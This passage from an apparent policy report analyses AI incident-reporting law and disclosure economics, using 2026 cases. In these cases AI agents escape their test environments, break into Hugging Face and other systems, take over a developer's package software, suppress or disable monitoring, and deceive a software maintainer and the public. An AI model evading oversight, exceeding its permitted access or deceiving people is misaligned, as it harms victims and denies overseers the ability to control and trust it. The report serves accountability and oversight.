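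One of Anthropic's incidents is a possible exception, because Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company. The law may have required a notice, depending on where the users lived and what the data contained, but Anthropic has not published either. The company that held the data would normally have to notify its users, but it can't do that if it doesn't know about the breach, so whether users are notified can depend on the AI developer choosing to tell the company first.

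### Lawsuits and investigations under general law

Authorities can also seek information themselves after an incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and then sent OpenAI a subpoena that also covered other incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and that attorneys general from 15 states were seeking information from OpenAI about the attack.

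Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

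This suit could affect what developers publish even though it does not rest on a missed reporting deadline. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive and that its lack of transparency has hidden the extent of its violations, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, which the public knows about mainly because OpenAI disclosed them in August. A lawyer at another developer could conclude that disclosing less is safer. But vague reassurances also carry legal risk, since Bonta is suing partly over them.

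In the United States, as in Australia, intent is the likely obstacle to a criminal case. Fischer and Presta explain that the main computer crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

### What the federal government has asked for

The federal government has responded mostly with agreements and requests. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence". CBS News describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". Fischer and Presta say it includes four layers of controls and audits. An audit can uncover an incident, but agreeing to audits does not by itself give anyone outside the company a right to be told about it.

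In October the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded immediate disclosure and then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. The task force used the word "must", but Congress had not passed a law setting a deadline or a penalty. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may comply anyway.

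NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published more specific voluntary practices the next day. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and strengthen controls before restarting. The practices also include channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the agencies.

The practices cover far more than the state laws do, because a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. If the practices had existed in the summer, OpenAI would have had something to report before its agents reached Hugging Face. On 5 July, staff found that the agents had taken over OpenAI's package software, which looks like a control incident. OpenAI could have declined to report it, but an early report might have led somebody outside the company to ask whether it was wise to restart the tests two days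 later.

California could give such federal standards legal force. SB 53 allows the emergency office to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that then chooses to follow the federal standard breaks California law if it fails to meet it. The October practices might qualify if the state judged them strict enough, although a developer could still choose to follow the state's narrower rules.

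Congress has considered a stronger approach, including a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. CNA quotes its sponsor calling it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". No such bill, including the FRONTIER Act, had become law by the end of November. Fischer and Presta wrote at that time that no federal law clearly required companies to report these incidents.

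### The other cases

California law treats the other break-ins during tests much like the Hugging Face intrusion. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the takeover of the German wiki, and the Gemini break-ins also lacked the required injuries or damage. Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer and the public in the UK AI Security Institute's test, but California's deception category applies only when a model deceives its own developer.

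The German wiki case shows how uncertain the European rules are. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which obligation OpenAI's report on it was meant to satisfy. The agents stole nothing, and The Next Web points out that a case with no measurable harm has no obvious reporting deadline. What the law required after the Gemini break-ins depends largely on whether any of the three companies was European, which Google has not disclosed.

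US and European reporting rules were of little help to the Australian government with the Medicare portal, and Australia had no AI reporting law of its own. Anthropic's false police tip and visa applications involved no security breach, so they did not trigger breach-notification laws. The Cathedral intrusion might have triggered them because it exposed some Anthropic customers' contact and account details, but many state laws cover only more sensitive information, such as identity numbers or passwords.

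In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' summary of Bonta's lawsuit. This event drew much less attention than the others, but it may be the closest match to California's deception category. If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, and the event would fit the category if it also demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have filed a report with California about it, but the law keeps such reports confidential.

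## Whether voluntary disclosure can replace mandatory reporting

Because the law required so little disclosure, most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from companies that chose to publish. Companies often won't disclose their worst incidents as readily as their minor ones, for reasons economists worked out in the 1980s, so voluntary disclosure may not be enough.

### Why silence can look innocent

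Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a company can't gain by hiding bad news if everyone knows it has news. Suppose outsiders know that every firm in a group has had an incident, with harm spread evenly from 0 to 100. They assume that a silent firm's harm is the average, 50, so any firm with harm below 50 does better to disclose. Once those firms have disclosed, the average among the rest is 75, so firms below 75 disclose too. This continues until nearly every firm has disclosed.

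The argument fails when outsiders can't tell whether there was anything to report. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a firm can then stay silent and pass for one with nothing to disclose. Amir, Levi and Livne applied his reasoning to hacking in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018).

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Of 100 firms, 50 have had an incident, again with harm from 0 to 100, and 50 have had none. If a firm discloses, outsiders mark it down by its true harm. They mark down every silent firm by the average harm of the silent group. Firms with harm below some threshold t therefore disclose, and the rest keep quiet. To find t:

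1. The number of firms hiding an incident is 50 × (1 − t/100), and their average harm is (100 + t)/2. Multiplying the two gives a total hidden harm of (10,000 − t²)/4.
2. The silent group also includes the 50 firms with no incident, so it has 100 − t/2 members.
3. Dividing the total harm by the number of members gives an average of (10,000 − t²)/(400 − 2t).
4. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so this average must equal t. Rearranging gives t² − 400t + 10,000 = 0, and t is about 27.

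About 13 firms disclose their incidents and 37 hide them. The hidden incidents have an average harm of 63, but outsiders mark silent firms down by only 27 because most silent firms had no incident. The public hears about only the mildest 27% of incidents.

Now suppose half of all hidden incidents become public anyway, and a firm caught hiding one loses an extra 20. A silent firm with harm x has an even chance of losing x + 20 or s, the average harm of the firms still silent. It discloses if x is less than half of (x + 20) plus half of s, which simplifies to x < s + 20. Half of the hiders have left the silent group, so s = (10,000 − t²)/(600 − 2t). Setting t = s + 20 gives t² − 640t + 22,000 = 0, so the disclosure threshold t rises to about 36.

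That is a modest improvement for a fairly high rate of exposure. Exposure removes firms that hid incidents from the silent group, so the remaining firms look better and s falls from 27 to about 16. Without the penalty of 20, exposure would lower the threshold to about 17. But the penalty works much better when exposure is likely. If nine in ten hidden incidents were exposed, the same penalty would lead every firm to disclose.

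Google's behaviour in 2026 fits the theory quite well, since it did not disclose the break-ins involving Gemini for seven weeks and confirmed them only after a newspaper asked. Anthropic's behaviour fits badly, because in July it disclosed three break-ins even though neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed anything. Anthropic may have expected exposure, as Irregular knew about the faulty tests and also worked for its rivals. Still, some companies disclose more than this simple model predicts.

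Anthropic also reduced the uncertainty that Dye described by publishing how many test runs it had searched, which gave outsiders some reason to believe there was little else to report. If every developer had to state what it had searched and found, with a penalty for lying, a developer could no longer hide an incident just by saying nothing.

### Hidden attacks on listed companies

Amir and colleagues tested the theory on 276 cyberattacks on 156 US listed companies between 2010 and 2015. The companies had disclosed 143 of the attacks by the time outsiders discovered them. They had withheld 47, meaning they had known about the attack for at least two days before an outsider revealed it. Outsiders found the other 86, which the companies treated as immaterial.

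In the month after a company disclosed an attack, its share price fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. After an outsider exposed a withheld attack, the average fall was 3.6%. Other measures give weaker evidence that withheld attacks were more serious. Withheld attacks scored 4.9 on a ten-point severity scale, against 4.3 for disclosed ones. Companies' own estimates of the damage averaged 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but that comparison used estimates from only 32 companies.

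The researchers also estimated how likely investors must think an attack is before a company discloses it. In Dye's theory, the disclosure threshold equals the chance that a silent firm is hiding something multiplied by the average hidden harm. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, the threshold is twice their average. Dividing twice the average disclosed loss (2 × 0.72) by the average hidden loss (3.56) gives a chance of about 40%. The same calculation on the invented example gives 42%, which is correct, since about 37 of its 87 silent firms are hiding an incident. Managers therefore seem to keep quiet until investors already think an attack fairly likely.

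The 40% is a rough figure. The researchers could study only hidden attacks that eventually became public, and if severe attacks are more likely to become public, this sample makes hidden attacks look more severe than they are overall. Investors may also punish a company for the concealment itself. The researchers adjusted for that and still found that companies had withheld the more severe attacks.

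Companies that disclosed had about 14 stock analysts following them on average, compared with 10 for companies that did not, and they had fewer weaknesses in their financial controls. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so much of the scrutiny they received in 2026 came from journalists and volunteer researchers.

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), three researchers' summary of their own work, says that companies usually justify silence by calling an attack immaterial, but that the real reason is probably fear of lawsuits. Clear legal duties seem to change managers' behaviour in at least one way. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it when state law clearly required them to report it. This effect will matter more once AI developers have sold shares to the public.

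### When a duty to report helps

A duty to report does little if a company expects nobody to check. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, built an economic model of two firms with connected computer systems, so that a breach at one can spread to the other. An authority collects breach reports and uses them to help firms protect themselves. Reporting costs a firm something in paperwork and reputation. If the firm stays silent and an auditor finds the breach, it pays that cost anyway, plus a fine. It therefore reports only when

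audit probability ≥ disclosure cost / (disclosure cost + fine).

With a disclosure cost of 0.2 and a fine of 1, the regulator has to audit one firm in six. It has to audit many more when disclosure costs are large. If going public would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, and the fine is $1 million, California's maximum per violation, the regulator would have to audit 95% of developers. If a confidential report cost the developer only $100,000, auditing about 9% would be enough. This is a good argument for keeping reports to authorities confidential, even though that makes it hard for outsiders to see whether the law works.

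Laube and Böhme conclude that mandatory reporting reduces the total cost of breaches under four conditions: breaches spread easily between firms, reporting is cheap, the authority makes good use of reports, and firms detect most of their breaches. AI developers meet the first condition because they share testers and software suppliers, and their agents have used one another's leaked credentials. But they don't yet detect most of their breaches. Whether reporting is cheap and useful depends largely on how governments design it.

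Auditors in the model can't distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so both pay the fine. A companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), predicts that firms will then spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some ways of enforcing the law could reverse this. More spending on detection would do AI developers little harm now, since OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare break-in. Both papers are theoretical, and the first assumes that an audit finds every breach, which no search of millions of transcripts is certain to do.

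### The American rule for critical infrastructure

Congress decided in 2022 that voluntary reporting, which the government had relied on until then, was not enough for ordinary cyberattacks on essential services. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the change addressed concerns that followed major attacks such as those on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline.

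Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a covered company will have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that its draft rule of April 2024 would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

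None of this is in force yet. CISA missed the deadline in the law and then its own target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and the rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law. Many companies had asked CISA for lighter duties, clearer definitions and less overlap with other reporting rules.

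The rule may also be a poor fit for AI agents. As drafted, it requires the company that suffers an incident to report it. In July that company would have been Hugging Face, which had already gone to law enforcement, though OpenAI might have had to report the damage to its own research systems.

A central collector of reports could still have helped, since OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their incidents by luck. In November CISA updated its voluntary reporting form so that organisations describe attackers' methods in standard terms, which makes it easier for staff to connect incidents that look unrelated.

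### Aviation's two systems

US aviation has combined voluntary and compulsory reporting for half a century. On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

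The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect reports of such near misses, but it also punishes pilots. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised this role would discourage people from reporting to it. The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the system. NASA began taking reports in April 1976 and has received more than 2.3 million and issued over 8,150 safety alerts.

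A report comes with a strip that identifies the sender. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It also removes names and other identifying details from the report. The FAA can't use the report in enforcement, but it can still act on evidence from another source. Even then, it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person meets four conditions, set out in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

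- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The protection falls short of immunity because the FAA may still record a violation. Reports about crimes and accidents are not confidential, and NASA forwards them to the relevant authorities with the names attached.

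Accidents also fall under a separate, mandatory system. Federal regulations in eCFR require aircraft operators to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, of any accident and of certain serious incidents. eCFR's *Reports and statements to be filed* also requires a written report within 10 days of an accident.

Aviation's list of serious incidents would be particularly worth copying. It includes a failure of the flight controls, whether or not the aircraft crashes. An AI law could similarly list events such as an agent gaining unauthorised internet access, taking administrator control of its developer's systems or tampering with logs. On-call staff could apply such a list at night, but they would struggle to apply California's test of "materially increased catastrophic risk".

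The system's anonymity would transfer less easily. NASA's reporters are mostly individual pilots, controllers and crew, and there are enough of them for a report to stay anonymous. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a report of agents leaving messages in a package store might identify the developer at once. But a channel for individuals, unlike one for companies, could let an engineer report a warning that managers had ignored. Some of the OpenAI staff who saw agents reaching the internet in May might have used such a channel.

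NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents its reporting system has prevented. The system also needs experts to read the reports, and in February 2026 it received 8,846 of them and issued 36 alerts.

### The case for voluntary disclosure

Voluntary disclosure can be faster and far more detailed than the law requires. OpenAI told the public about its agents the day after identifying them, and Hugging Face published 23 pages that other companies could use in their own defences. OpenAI also disclosed the warnings it had missed.

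Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, fears that badly designed rules would end voluntary disclosure. He argues that AI is changing too fast for the oversight used in mature industries, so policy should aim for rapid disclosure and joint repair. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* quotes him as saying that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide problems because reporting them "would automatically trigger punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns".

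Laseter has a point, since California's lawsuit against OpenAI draws partly on failings that the company had itself disclosed.

Laseter objects to punishing companies for what they report, but a law can require reports without doing that. It can penalise companies for staying silent and restrict how authorities use their reports, as aviation rules do. Companies can still fear punishment without a reporting law. OpenAI faced a subpoena and a lawsuit although California officials had decided that it had nothing to report. Under a voluntary system, a company that fears punishment can say nothing, often legally.

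Laseter's colleague Chris Parker takes a middle position and compares AI incidents to product recalls. A manufacturer often discovers a defect that customers and regulators can't see, so it needs an incentive to disclose it and a credible penalty for failing to act. The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer may not be able to remove a behaviour the way a carmaker can replace a faulty part.

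A contract could provide some of the incentives. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay money into a scheme when they join and get it back in instalments if they take part in good faith. This wouldn't require Congress to act. But a developer that hid an incident would appear to be acting in good faith until someone discovered it.

### The case for a legal duty

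Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should be mandatory because developers know much more about their models than governments do and may be reluctant to share the worst of what they know. They also object that a voluntary system draws more scrutiny to companies that offer information than to those that don't. OpenAI and Anthropic spent the summer answering questions about their incidents, while Google avoided most such questions until September.

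In July the two authors listed questions that companies might never answer under a voluntary system. OpenAI has since answered several, including how it detected the incident and whether there had been earlier warnings, but it still hasn't published the prompts its agents received. This is more than the authors expected, but it took five weeks of public pressure, and few of the year's other incidents got nearly as much attention.

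GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations. The table pairs each with a 2026 event it might have affected.

| Recommendation | Event |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over its package software |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the year's incidents began there |
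| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood Research could not examine how OpenAI's staff had responded |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Hugging Face could not identify its attacker |
| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI wiped the agents' message board while rebuilding a system |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI's admissions reappeared in a lawsuit |
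| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July and agents escaped again |

Reporting near misses would probably have done the most good. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)* counts near misses as incidents and draws on nine safety-critical industries. The other airline's escape before the 1974 crash shows why near misses matter. OpenAI had a comparable warning on 5 July, four days before its agents began attacking Hugging Face. A report within 72 hours would have reached an authority by 8 July, but it would have helped only if somebody there had read it at once and had the power to delay the tests.

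A safe harbour needs careful limits. Aviation's version protects the report but not the conduct it describes, so a victim could still use its own logs to sue. Aviation also denies protection to anyone found in violation in the previous five years, which would work badly for AI. A developer found in violation once would lose protection for years, just when regulators most wanted to hear from it. Withdrawing protection for late or misleading reports would be better.

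Independent investigation should be compulsory only for the worst cases, because it is slow and exposes trade secrets. But the investigators need a legal right to documents and interviews.

The best reason to doubt mandates is CIRCIA's history, which shows that a government can spend years deciding what counts as an incident. AI agents may be doing something quite different by the time it finishes. A broad definition could also lead companies afraid of fines to over-report. When Anthropic searched its old transcripts, an automated scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and such a company might report far too many of them. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators adjust the definition as they learn. They would also accept a simple notice first when a fuller report would interfere with containing the damage, and periodic reports for less urgent matters.

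Mandatory reporting may also encourage companies to do the minimum, but there is little sign that it stops them from publishing more. For example, OpenAI privately notified the European Commission about the Hugging Face attack and later published 37 pages about it.

### What voluntary practice has achieved

Victims need to hear about incidents quickly, and voluntary notification has not been reliable enough. OpenAI alerted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, but took about a month to alert the Australian government. A legal duty to send a short notice within 72 hours of discovery would be a very small burden on a developer.

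Companies have helped other defenders much more when no law required them to disclose. Hugging Face's timeline was probably more useful than anything a regulator would have extracted from the company, and the three companies that disclosed Rapid Reset in 2023 did similarly well. Governments should mostly leave disclosure to companies, but protect them when they share technical evidence in good faith.

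Authorities received some private notices in 2026, but too few to rely on. The European Commission heard from OpenAI and Anthropic before the public did, but it had to send formal requests to learn how many incidents had occurred. Officials deciding whether a developer should restart a dangerous test can't depend on that developer choosing to inform them. They need a compulsory, confidential report that covers near misses.

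Voluntary inquiries into causes have gone further than a sceptic might have expected. METR and Redwood Research corrected OpenAI's explanation of its agents' motives, and Anthropic corrected its own account of Claude's behaviour. But both inquiries focused on the models, and only an investigator with legal powers is likely to find out why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue.

Voluntary disclosure has failed almost completely as a way to count incidents. Even the 2.3 million voluntary reports NASA has collected can't show how often pilots make a particular mistake, because nobody knows how many made it without reporting it. A useful count of AI incidents would require every developer to define incidents and search for them in the same way.
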